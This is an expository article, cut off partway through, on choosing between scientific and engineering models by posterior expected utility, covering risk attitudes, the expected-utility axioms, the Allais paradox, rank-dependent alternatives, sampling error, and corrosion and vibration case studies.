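# Choosing among models by posterior expected utility, and how attitudes to risk change the choice

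## The decision and the terms needed to describe it

Bayesian decision theory is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing an action when the consequences depend on something unknown. One use of it is to choose between models. An engineer who needs to forecast how fast steel will corrode, or how a machine will vibrate, can often find several suitable models and has to adopt one. Under the theory, the engineer scores how useful each model would be, averages that score over everything still uncertain about the model, and adopts the model with the highest average. Two people with the same data and the same candidate models can reasonably adopt different ones if they differ only in how much they dislike risk.

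The statistical half of the method goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes, which Richard Price published, and to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who published the theorem now named after Bayes (van de Schoot, Depaoli and colleagues, 2021, *Bayesian statistics and modelling*). The same paper notes that the tools became prominent in applied statistics only in the past fifty years. The decision half has spread more slowly. *Bayesian decision theory for wildlife management under uncertainty* (Gimenez, Keller and Milleret, 2026) notes that most analyses in ecology stop after describing the uncertainty, which often leaves decision-makers without numerical guidance.

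### Models and their parameters

Here, a model is a formula or computer program that turns known quantities into a forecast. A candidate model is one that the decision-maker could adopt. Most models contain parameters, which are numbers that have to come from data.

*Bayesian Data Integration and Model Updating in Probabilistic Digital Twins* (2026) gives the example of a canal's steel wall, 8.5 millimetres thick when new. In the corrosion model, the wall loses $A\,t^{0.744}$ millimetres of thickness in $t$ years. The engineers do not know the parameter $A$, which is the loss in the first year. If $A$ is 0.1, the wall loses about 0.33 millimetres in five years and 1.8 in fifty. If $A$ is 0.2, it loses twice as much. Inspectors measure the loss every five years, but their measurements contain errors, so no single inspection settles the value of $A$.

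Before any inspection the engineers have some idea of $A$, perhaps from other walls. They write it down as a probability for each possible value, and this is the prior distribution. After a measurement they ask, for each value of $A$, how probable that measurement would have been if the value were the true one. Statisticians call the answer the likelihood. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior distribution: the probabilities of the parameter's values after the data have come in. With $\theta$ for the parameters and $y$ for the data,

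$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

van de Schoot and colleagues describe the posterior as a compromise between prior knowledge and observed evidence.

In an invented example, $A$ can only be 0.1 or 0.2, and the engineers start by thinking the two values equally likely. At five years the formula predicts a loss of 3.9% of the wall's thickness if $A$ is 0.1 and 7.8% if it is 0.2. The inspectors measure 5%. Their errors follow a bell-shaped normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which means that about two-thirds of readings fall within 2 points of the true loss and about 95% within 4. A reading of 5% is 2.3 times as probable if $A$ is 0.1 as it is if $A$ is 0.2, so the probability of 0.1 rises from 50% to about 70%. At ten years the formula predicts 6.5% or 13%, and the inspectors measure 7.5%, which raises the probability of 0.1 to 99%.

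In practice, parameters can take any value in a range, and most models have several, so the rescaling step can seldom be done with an exact formula. Statisticians instead have a computer draw samples from the posterior. The share of samples in any region of parameter values is approximately that region's posterior probability. If 700 of 1,000 samples have $A$ below 0.15, the posterior probability that $A$ is below 0.15 is about 70%. Posterior probabilities and means can be estimated by counting and averaging samples.

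Silionis and Anyfantis (2024), in *On decision-theoretic model assessment for structural deterioration monitoring*, did this for two corrosion models. They put a steel specimen in salt water under load, sped up the corrosion with an electric potential, and recorded the strain in the metal for about 20 hours. One of their models for the thickness loss is a logistic curve,

$$\frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta t)}},$$

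which levels off at a ceiling $\gamma$. The other, which they call exponential, makes the loss proportional to $\alpha\,(t-t_0)^{\beta}$, where $t_0$ is the moment corrosion begins, and it has no ceiling when $\beta$ is positive. Their priors were loose. For the rate $\alpha$ of the exponential model, for instance, they treated every value between 0.1 and 1.5 as equally likely. They ran the sampling program eight times over, took 2,000 samples from each run and checked that the runs agreed. Each sample holds one value for every parameter of the model, and so picks out one complete corrosion curve. A candidate model together with its posterior is therefore a whole bundle of forecasts, some more probable than others. Two such bundles can agree about the hours already measured and part ways afterwards, when one kind of curve flattens and the other keeps climbing.

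### From a posterior to one number

Two sets of forecasts are hard to compare directly, so to rank models the decision-maker first has to say which measured quantity matters, called the attribute. In *Bayesian decision-theoretic model selection for monitored systems*, Kamariotis and Chatzi (2023) name two attributes for engineering models: how precisely the model recovers the quantity of interest and how much computing it needs. In other problems the attribute might be a failure rate or a sum of money.

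The choice of attribute alone can determine which model to choose. Kamariotis and Chatzi compare a simple model of a vibrating device, with one moving mass and three uncertain parameters, with a fuller model that has two masses and six parameters. The simple model does better at predicting how strongly the device responds to a measured shaking at its base. But the device has two resonant frequencies and the simple model can produce only one, so an engineer who needs both should choose the fuller model.

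The decision-maker chooses a utility function, which assigns a number to each value of the attribute, and ranks options by the average of that number. The function can combine several attributes on one scale. In *Decision Analysis*, a chapter in the user's guide to the statistical programming language Stan, a commuter chooses between walking, cycling, public transport and a cab. The commuter values time at 25 dollars an hour, so a trip that costs $c$ dollars and takes $t$ hours has utility $-(c+25t)$. An hour's free walk has utility −25 and a fifteen-minute cab ride for 12 dollars has utility −18.25, so the commuter takes the cab.

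When the outcome is uncertain, the score is the expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Gimenez and colleagues illustrate it with a computer that is in good condition with probability 0.4 and in poor condition with probability 0.6. The computer is worth €30 to its owner in good condition and nothing in poor condition. A repair costs €10 and always succeeds. Utility here is the net amount of money. Repairing yields €20 whatever the condition, so its expected utility is 20. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 0 = 12, so the owner should repair. If the probability of good condition were above two-thirds, doing nothing would have the higher expected utility.

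For a candidate model $M$ the unknown condition is the vector of parameters, and the probabilities come from the posterior. Write $x_M(\theta)$ for the value of the attribute if the parameters are $\theta$, and $u$ for the utility function. The posterior expected utility is

$$\int u\big(x_M(\theta)\big)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u\big(x_M(\theta_n)\big),$$

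where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ are the posterior samples. The right-hand side is the part people compute. For each sample, work out the attribute, convert it to utility, and take the plain average over the list. Kamariotis and Chatzi did so with 1,000 samples for each of their two models, and each model ended up with a single number. The case for ranking by an average, and not by the worst outcome, say, rests on conditions for consistent preference that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

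### Attitudes to risk

In both the commuter and computer owner examples, utility is assumed to be linear in money. The Stan chapter notes that analysts usually assume it is concave, meaning that each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. The shape of the utility curve determines how the decision-maker treats a gamble.

*Attitudes toward Risk*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Wolitzky, defines the attitudes by a choice between a gamble and receiving its mean payout for certain. For every possible gamble, a risk-averse person prefers the mean, a risk-neutral person is indifferent, and a risk-seeking person (Wolitzky's word is "risk-loving") prefers the gamble. Plenty of people insure their houses and also buy lottery tickets, so none of these labels fits them. Wolitzky then states the theorem that a person who maximises expected utility is risk-averse exactly when the utility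 function is concave, risk-neutral when it is linear, and risk-seeking when it is convex, so that each further dollar adds at least as much utility as the one before.

Autor (2016), in *Uncertainty, Risk Preference, and Expected Utility Theory*, considers three people who are offered a coin flip that pays two dollars on heads and nothing on tails, with a mean of one dollar. Their utilities for $w$ dollars are $w$, $\sqrt{w}$ and $w^2$. All three give a certain dollar a utility of 1, so each can choose between the flip and the certain dollar by comparing the flip's expected utility with 1.

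- With the straight line $w$, the flip averages ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, and the person does not mind either way.
- With the concave $\sqrt{w}$, it averages ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.41 = 0.71, and the person takes the certain dollar.
- With the convex $w^2$, it averages ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and the person flips the coin.

Starting from one dollar, a person with square-root utility gains 0.41 units of utility by moving up to two dollars and loses one unit by dropping to zero. A person with squared utility gains three units and loses one. Autor also calculates the flip's certainty equivalent, which is the certain sum that would be exactly as good as the flip. It is $1 for linear utility, $0.50 for square-root utility and $1.41 for squared utility.

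The general fact behind the example is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, who proved it in 1906. For a concave $u$ and any uncertain quantity $X$,

$$E[u(X)] \le u(E[X]),$$

where $E$ stands for the average. For a convex $u$ the sign turns round. The proof needs one picture. Draw the straight line that just touches the curve at the mean. A concave curve never rises above that line, so the average of the curve cannot exceed the average of the line. Averages pass straight through a linear function, so the average of the line is its height at the mean, which is $u(E[X])$. In Autor's example the line touching $\sqrt{w}$ at one dollar has height 0.5 at zero and 1.5 at two dollars, which average to 1. The curve itself has heights 0 and 1.41, lower at both ends.

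How far the average falls depends on the spread as well as the curve. Autor lists four gambles, each with a mean of 50 cents. Applying the square root and the square to them gives these averages:

| Gamble | Standard deviation | Average of $\sqrt{w}$ | Average of $w^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 cents for certain | $0.00 | 0.707 | 0.250 |
| 100 flips, 1 cent for each head | $0.05 | 0.706 | 0.253 |
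| 4 flips, 25 cents for each head | $0.25 | 0.669 | 0.313 |
| 1 flip, $1 for a head | $0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the rows. A person with square-root utility ranks them from top to bottom, and a person with squared utility ranks them from bottom to top. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number does not change its rankings.

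### A port with two corrosion models

The same question arises when the choice is between models instead of gambles. For example, a port authority might want a corrosion-forecasting model to decide when to inspect, coat and replace the steel in a long quay. It has two candidates, model A and model B. The attribute is the amount, in millions of euros a year, that the port would save compared with its present practice if it planned maintenance by a given model. These savings are uncertain because the models' parameters are uncertain. The port's analysts calculate the yearly savings for each posterior sample from each model and find that they are roughly normally distributed for both.

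| | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Range holding about 95% of the probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 8.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 to 9.0 |
| Model B | 8.4 | 2.0 | 4.5 to 12.3 |

The standard deviations describe how unsure the analysts are about what each model would save in an average year, not how savings vary between good and bad years. Model A has about a 2% chance of saving less than 7 million and a 2% chance of saving more than 9 million. For model B, those chances are about 24% and 38%.

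Model B would save the port 400,000 euros more each year on average, but the analysts are four times as uncertain about it. Which model should the port adopt?

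## Why maximise expected utility

### Bernoulli and the St Petersburg gamble

Model B has the higher mean saving, so a port authority that looked only at the mean would adopt it. Early writers on probability valued every gamble this way, by its mean payoff. In 1713 the Swiss scholar Nicolas Bernoulli sent the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort a puzzle that made the rule hard to accept. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. The problem is to find how much the game is worth to Paul.

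The probability that heads first comes on toss $n$ is $1/2^n$, and the prize is then $2^{n-1}$ ducats, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to the mean prize. The number of tosses has no limit, so the mean is infinite. Yet Nicolas remarked that any sensible person would gladly sell the chance to play for twenty ducats. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an answer in Latin in 1738, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954).

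Daniel proposed to average the utility of the prizes instead of the prizes themselves. He assumed that a small gain is worth less to a person the richer that person already is, in inverse proportion to wealth. Adding up many such small gains gives a logarithm. If Paul owns $a$ ducats, the game is worth the sum $D$ that solves

$$\ln(a+D)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\,\ln\!\left(a+2^{n-1}\right).$$

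$D$ is the game's certainty equivalent. It is two ducats if Paul owns nothing, about three if he owns ten, four if he owns a hundred and six if he owns a thousand. Gabriel Cramer had already suggested in 1728 that utility might grow as the square root of money, which gives a value of 2.9 ducats.

The same rule explains insurance. Bernoulli imagines a merchant, Caius, whose cargo will fetch 10,000 rubles if it reaches St Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The mean loss is 500 rubles, so a merchant who considers only the mean would not insure, whatever his wealth. With logarithmic utility, Caius should insure if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and an insurer should accept if he owns more than about 14,243 rubles. Bernoulli also saw that if utility is linear in wealth, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising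 the mean, and that maximising the mean is nearly right whenever the stakes are small compared with a person's wealth.

Bernoulli's logarithm was a guess about how people value money, and he gave no argument for his rule of averaging utilities. The logarithm also resolves the St Petersburg paradox only for some payoffs. If Peter pays in units of utility instead of ducats, the expected utility is infinite again (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022).

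### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the missing argument in 1944. They began with a person's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, and an outcome may itself be another lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four conditions, or axioms, on these preferences:

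- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger lottery, and leaving the rest alone, does not make that lottery worse.

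The usual defence of transitivity is that a person without it can lose money for nothing. Someone who holds A and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little for each swap and end up with A again and less money. Most people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill despite the tiny chance of a fatal accident. This supports continuity even when one outcome is death, a case where it looks doubtful because few people would say they would risk their lives for ten dollars. The argument for independence is that a part shared by two lotteries gives no reason to prefer either of them.

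Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function exists such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof also shows what utility measures. Suppose the port's yearly saving can only lie between 4 and 12 million euros, and we set the utility of 4 million to 0 and of 12 million to 1. The utility of 8 million is then the chance of 12 million, with 4 million otherwise, that the port would find exactly as good as 8 million for certain. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a chance exists. If it is 60%, 8 million has a utility of 0.6.

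A model might save 4, 8 or 12 million with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. By independence, the port can replace the 8 million with the 60% lottery that is just as good. That leaves only 4 and 12 million as outcomes, with a ½ × 0.6 + ¼ = 0.55 chance of 12 million. Every model reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and the port prefers a higher chance. That chance is the model's expected utility. A certain 8 million has an expected utility of 0.6, so the port prefers it to the uncertain model, although both have a mean of 8 million.

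The port chose 0 and 1 arbitrarily for the two ends of the scale. If it had chosen 1 and 5, the utility of 8 million would have been 3.4 and the uncertain model's average utility would have been 3.2, so the ranking would have stayed the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but the larger of two temperature differences is the larger on both scales. A utility of zero therefore has no special meaning, nor does "twice as much utility", and one person's utilities cannot be compared with another's without further assumptions.

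Other changes to the utilities can change the choice. Squaring the port's utilities gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which still rank the three certain sums correctly. But the certain 8 million now scores 0.36 and the uncertain model 0.43, so the choice switches to the uncertain model.

### What the axioms leave open

The port could have given an answer other than 60% and still obeyed the axioms. If it had said 50%, its utilities at 4, 8 and 12 million would lie on a straight line, and if it had said 40%, the curve through them would be convex. The outcomes need not even be quantities. The encyclopedia's example uses holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, for which it makes no sense to ask whether the utility is straight or curved.

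Risk neutrality is therefore an extra assumption about one decision-maker and one attribute, and a person who departs from it is no less rational under the axioms. Hansson and Mayer (2013), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, give an example from computer search, where a program can either take a certain solution of 55 moves or toss a coin for one of 10 moves or 90. Shorter is better, and the coin toss has a mean of 50 moves, so a risk-neutral user tosses the coin. If 10 moves has utility 1 and 90 moves has utility 0, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5. A linear utility function would give the 55-move solution 0.44. Hansson and Mayer's cautious user gives it 0.6 and takes it. Their other user badly needs a short solution, so gives 55 moves only 0.1 and tosses the coin.

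### Savage and the probabilities

The lotteries of von Neumann and Morgenstern have given probabilities, as in roulette, but the port is not given a probability that model B would save less than 7 million. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had outlined a similar result in 1926.

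Savage starts with states of the world, which the decision-maker cannot control, and outcomes, which the decision-maker cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For the port, a state is one set of true values for all the unknown parameters, adopting model A is an act, and the outcome is the resulting saving. Probabilities come from choices between bets. Suppose an engineer can bet that the steel will lose less than 0.15 millimetres in its first year, or bet that it will lose more, for the same prize. If the engineer bets on "less", they consider it more probable. Savage requires that the size of the prize should not change this choice, and adds a condition that lets the decision-maker divide events as finely as needed, so that the comparisons determine exact probabilities. His form of independence, the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts lead to the same outcome in some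 states, the choice between them should not depend on what that shared outcome is.

Savage proved from six axioms of this kind that the person acts as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function that is again fixed except for its origin and unit.

Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones, such as an act that gives a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The states must also be independent of the choice. The corrosion rate of bare steel can serve as a state because it does not depend on which model the port adopts, but the condition of the quay in twenty years cannot, because the model determines when the port coats the steel.

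To use the theory after an inspection, the port also needs a rule for updating its probabilities. Kadane and Dickey (1980), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Simplification of Models*, apply both to choosing between models. The decision-maker maximises expected utility and updates the prior to a posterior whenever new data arrive.

They refer readers to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer for the details of the updating. In 1961 Raiffa and Schlaifer had treated what statisticians call natural conjugate priors, which are chosen so that the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior. Updating then means changing a few numbers. Suppose the port's prior for model B's yearly saving is normal, with mean 8.0 million and standard deviation 2.83 million, and a trial whose error has the same standard deviation gives 8.8 million. The posterior is also normal, with a mean halfway between,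 at 8.4 million, and a standard deviation of 2.83/√2 = 2.0 million. These are the figures the port has for model B. With a posterior in this form, the expected utility of each decision often has an exact formula, which was useful in 1961, when computers were scarce.

Maximising expected utility and updating by Bayes' theorem also support each other. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who does both never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding.

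### The Allais choices

Critics attack the independence axiom most. The French economist Maurice Allais did so in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953), with a pair of choices now presented with various sums of money. In one common version, a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides the prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
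| 99% gamble | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| 11% chance of $1m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Asked to choose between the certain million and the 99% gamble, most people take the certain million. Asked to choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, most take the chance of $5 million. Each choice looks sensible, but nobody who maximises expected utility can make both. Writing $u$ for the utility of each sum in millions, preferring the certain million means

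$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1)+0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0).$$

Preferring the 10% chance of $5 million means

$$0.10\,u(5)+0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1)+0.89\,u(0), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.10\,u(5)+0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1).$$

The two results contradict each other whatever the values of $u$, so changing the curvature of $u$ cannot reconcile them. In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options within each pair, $1 million in one pair and nothing in the other. The two pairs are identical without that column, so independence requires the same preference in both.

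Many people make choices that expected utility cannot describe. Balcombe and Fraser (2015), in *Parametric preference functionals under risk in the gain domain*, fitted 549 models to choices between gambles from an earlier experiment. Models that reweight the probabilities did best, both for the participants as a group and for most of them individually, though the shape of the reweighting differed a good deal from person to person. This is evidence about how people choose, but a port looking for a rule needs to know how it ought to choose.

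### Caution without curvature

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed a theory, now classed as a rank-dependent utility theory, in which an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. A cautious person gives extra weight to the bad ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a version called risk-weighted expected utility and defended it as a theory of rational choice in *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014). She argues that expected utility neglects how much weight a person gives to the worse and better possibilities, which she considers part of rationality.

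Put the outcomes in order from worst, $x_1$, to best, $x_n$. The value of a gamble $X$ is

$$u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(X\ge x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big].$$

The person gives the worst outcome full weight, because they will get at least that much. They weight each further improvement by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of getting at least that far and $r$ is the risk function. If $r(p)=p$, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

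Autor's coin flip for two dollars or nothing is worth 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 50 cents to a person with a straight-line utility and $r(p)=p^2$, the same as to a person with square-root utility. Their valuations differ once $100 is guaranteed and the coin pays either $100 or $102. The person with square-root utility values this flip at a quarter of a cent less than its mean of $101, because the square-root curve is almost straight between those amounts. The person who squares the chances still values it at 50 cents less than the mean.

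With straight-line utility, squaring the chances means valuing a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. For a normal distribution, that average is 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. This makes model A worth 8.0 − 0.28 = 7.72 million to the port and model B 8.4 − 1.13 = 7.27 million. So a port that values every extra euro equally can prefer model A, even though model B has the higher expected utility.

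The theory also allows the Allais choices. With a straight-line utility and $r(p)=p^2$, the 99% gamble is worth $1.02 million, just above the certain million, so the person takes the gamble. With $r(p)=p^3$, the gamble is worth 0.99³ × 1 + 0.1³ × 4 = 0.974 million, so the person takes the certain million. The 10% chance of $5 million is then worth $0.0050 million and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth $0.0013 million, so the person takes the chance of $5 million.

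### Replies and the problem of plans

Some defenders of expected utility say that the Allais table leaves out regret. They argue that someone who turns down a guaranteed million and then draws ticket 1 gets nothing and regrets the choice, which is worse than getting nothing from ticket 1 in the other pair. Describing the two outcomes differently removes the contradiction. But a fine enough description can make any choice consistent with the theory, and a theory that permits every choice gives no guidance. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, nonetheless defends the orthodox theory by arguing that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows.

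Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility is too strict, but they reject her theory. They hold that someone indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting chance pick one of them. The person who squares the chances violates this principle, because they value the two-dollar coin flip and a certain 50 cents equally but value a random choice between the two less. If a second coin decides which they get, they have a 75% chance of at least 50 cents, including a 25% chance of two dollars, which is worth 0.5625 × 0.5 + 0.0625 × 1.5 = 37.5 cents to them. They would pay up to 12.5 cents to avoid the second toss.

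The most discussed argument concerns plans in a two-stage version of the Allais lottery. A ticket from 12 to 100 settles the prize at once, while a ticket from 1 to 11 gives the person a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. When tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, a person with the usual Allais preferences plans, before the draw, to take the certain million. When those tickets pay nothing, the same person plans to gamble. But once a ticket from 1 to 11 has come up, the two situations are identical, so whichever option the person then prefers goes against one of the plans.

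With $r(p)=p^3$ and utility linear in money, the gamble is then worth (10/11)³ × 5 = 3.76 million, so the person abandons the plan of taking the certain million and gambles instead. If they foresee this, they would pay up to about $25,700 before the draw to have the option to gamble removed. Someone who obeys independence never has a reason to pay for this. The economist Peter Hammond generalised this in the 1970s and 1980s, showing that only a person who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' theorem can carry out, in every sequence of decisions, whichever plan looked best at the start.

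Hammond assumes that people choose at each stage by their preferences at that stage. Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, who defend theories without the independence axiom, reject this assumption. McClennen argues that a resolute person makes the best plan at the outset and sticks to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this makes sense, since someone who sticks to a plan not to gamble, but really prefers to gamble when the time comes, is choosing against their own preferences. If they care about keeping to plans, the description of the outcomes should include that. This objection is stronger for a single person than for an organisation, which can sign a contract that removes the later choice.

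Such a commitment also prevents the organisation from responding to what it learns. Without independence, Good's result fails, and a decision-maker may even pay to avoid free evidence. Buchak accepts this, arguing that gathering evidence can be good for a person's beliefs and still be a bad choice given their aims. The problem might never come up for a port that picks one model and keeps it for good, but a port that inspects its steel every few years and then reconsiders the model would face it repeatedly.

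## How each model is scored by its posterior expected utility

If the port accepts the argument for expected utility, it has to score each of its corrosion models by the average utility over the model's posterior samples. If the attribute leaves out the cost of using the model, the port subtracts that cost from the average. It then adopts the model with the highest score.

To get the yearly saving for one sample, the analysts project its corrosion curve forward, add up what maintenance and damage would cost the port if it planned by that model, and subtract the total from what the port pays now. Suppose four samples from model A give savings of 7.4, 7.9, 8.1 and 8.6 million euros, and four from model B give 6.1, 8.0, 8.9 and 10.6. If utility is simply the saving in millions, the scores are the averages, 8.0 for model A and 8.4 for model B, so model B is chosen. But if model B needs extra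 sensors that cost 0.5 million a year, its score drops to 7.9 and model A is chosen.

Statisticians often choose the model with the highest posterior probability instead. Ramoni (2013), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations of Graphical Model Selection*, points out that this also maximizes posterior expected utility, if the utility is 1 for choosing the true model and 0 for choosing any other. A model's expected utility is then the probability that it is true. This utility would be odd for the port, because neither of its corrosion curves is exactly true, and a curve that is wrong by a hundredth of a millimetre would score no better than one that is wrong by five millimetres. *Model selection in applied science and engineering* (2007) similarly objects that the classical methods ignore what the model is for, and gives examples in which they choose unsatisfactory models when data are scarce.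 It proposes a utility function that reflects the model's intended use.

### How many samples are enough

The average over the samples is only an estimate of the posterior expected utility, because another set of samples would give a slightly different average. The typical size of the error is the standard error,

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $N$ utilities. If the utilities have a standard deviation of 0.05, then 1,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.0016. Four times as many samples would halve it. They would not reduce the 0.05, which comes from uncertainty about the parameters and shrinks only with more data.

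The port needs enough samples to rank its two models reliably. With ten samples from each, the standard error is 0.16 million euros for model A and 0.63 million for model B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.65 million. This is more than model B's true lead of 0.4 million, so the analysts would have about a 27% chance of ranking the models wrongly. With 1,000 samples from each, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.065 million, and a wrong ranking is extremely unlikely.

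These figures assume the samples are independent. Many sampling programs move through the posterior step by step, so each sample resembles the one before it. The usual correction is to replace $N$ with the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would estimate the mean equally well. *The Metropolis algorithm* (2023) explains this correction for epidemiologists. If 1,000 samples are equivalent to 250 independent ones, the standard error doubles from 0.0016 to 0.0032. *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* (2023) gives the rule of thumb that 100 effective samples reduce the standard error to a tenth of the posterior standard deviation, and 10,000 reduce it to a hundredth. For model B's yearly saving, those are errors of 200,000 and 20,000 euros.

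Rare disasters need more samples than this rule suggests. If one in a thousand of model B's possible parameter values also led to a collapse costing 500 million euros, model B's expected saving would fall by 0.5 million, enough to make model A the better choice. Yet 1,000 independent samples have a 37% chance of including no such value, in which case the analysts would miss the problem.

Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, describe this as a general weakness. The theory recommends the best decision only if the average is over the true posterior, and the usual approximations may be inaccurate in the regions that matter most for the decision. They therefore fit the approximation with the utility in mind, giving up a little general accuracy to support better decisions. Adding a constant to the utility should not change any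 decision, but in their calculation it weakens this adjustment, so they recommend a scale on which the lowest possible utility is zero.

### A vibration test with two models

Kamariotis and Chatzi applied the procedure to a test rig that engineers had built as a shared challenge for comparing methods. A small mass can oscillate inside a frame about ten times as heavy. An engineer strikes the frame with a hammer that measures the force of the blow, and sensors record the acceleration of the frame and the small mass.

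The one-mass model takes the frame's measured motion as input and predicts how the small mass responds. Its three uncertain parameters are the small mass, its damping and the stiffness of its mounting. The two-mass model takes the hammer blow as input and also predicts the frame's motion, so it adds the same three parameters for the frame. Kamariotis and Chatzi gave every parameter a normal prior with a standard deviation between 5% and 15% of its mean, then updated both models on the measured strength of the small mass's vibration at frequencies from 0 to 100 hertz.

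Their attribute is the normalised error. If $y_j$ is the measured strength at frequency $j$ and $\hat{y}_j$ is the model's prediction, the error for one sample is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j(\hat{y}_j-y_j)^2}{\sum_j y_j^2}}.$$

A perfect model has an error of 0, and a model that predicts no vibration at all has an error of 1. They convert errors to utilities with a straight line, which represents a risk-neutral attitude. They mention that decision-makers with other risk profiles would use other curves, but do not calculate any scores with those curves.

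The expected utility was 0.852 for the one-mass model and 0.684 for the two-mass model. If utility falls linearly from 1 at no error to 0 at an error of 1, the average errors were 0.148 and 0.316. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the gap of 0.168. Utilities between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so with 1,000 independent samples for each model, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.022. Even if each model's samples were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the gap would be more than twice the standard error.

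The result depends on each model's input. The vibration has two peaks, one from the frame and one from the small mass. The one-mass formula has only one resonance, but it reproduces both peaks in this test because its input, the measured motion of the frame, already contains the frame's peak. The scores therefore compare each formula together with its input measurement, and an engineer who could not measure the frame's motion should not rely on them. Kamariotis and Chatzi also used the same measurements to update and judge the models, which can make a model look better than it is.

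They did not calculate computing time, the second attribute they name. It could not have changed this choice, however much the engineer cares about it, because the one-mass model is both more accurate and faster to run.

Kamariotis and Chatzi reach the opposite conclusion for an engineer who needs both resonant frequencies. They assume that only the acceleration of the small mass is available, so the frame's motion cannot supply the missing peak. They chose the two-mass model by inspection, without calculating an expected utility for either model. To calculate one, they would have had to decide how bad it is to miss a peak.

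Platz (2025), in *Tutorial and Application of Bayesian Statistics on Assessing Model Form Uncertainty*, studies the same two kinds of model on the same challenge, treating the assumptions in each model as hypotheses and the measured vibration as evidence about them. Platz assesses how far the data support a model's assumptions, while Kamariotis and Chatzi assess which model is more useful for a given purpose.

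### A corrosion test with five models

Silionis and Anyfantis extended Kamariotis and Chatzi's approach. They wanted the score to reflect how well a model supports decisions about safety, because two models can fit the measurements equally well and still give different estimates of how close the structure is to failing.

In a 20-hour corrosion test, a steel specimen rested on two supports while a piston pressed on it between them. Only a rectangular patch of its surface was exposed to the salt water. The strain stayed steady for about 200 minutes, then grew until about minute 1,100, when waste from the reaction had built up and corrosion stalled. A scan after the test showed that the patch had thinned most near its edges.

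Silionis and Anyfantis compared five models that calculate strain from a loss of thickness. Four of them use the finite element method, which divides an object into many small pieces and calculates the forces between them.

| Model | How it represents the specimen | Where the steel thins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam formula | A single equation for a bending beam | Evenly, over the whole specimen |
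| Solid, even | Finite elements, three-dimensional blocks | Evenly, over the exposed patch |
| Shell, even | Finite elements, thin plates | Evenly, over the exposed patch |
| Solid, scanned | Finite elements, three-dimensional blocks | In three zones, based on the scan |
| Shell, scanned | Finite elements, thin plates | In three zones, based on the scan |

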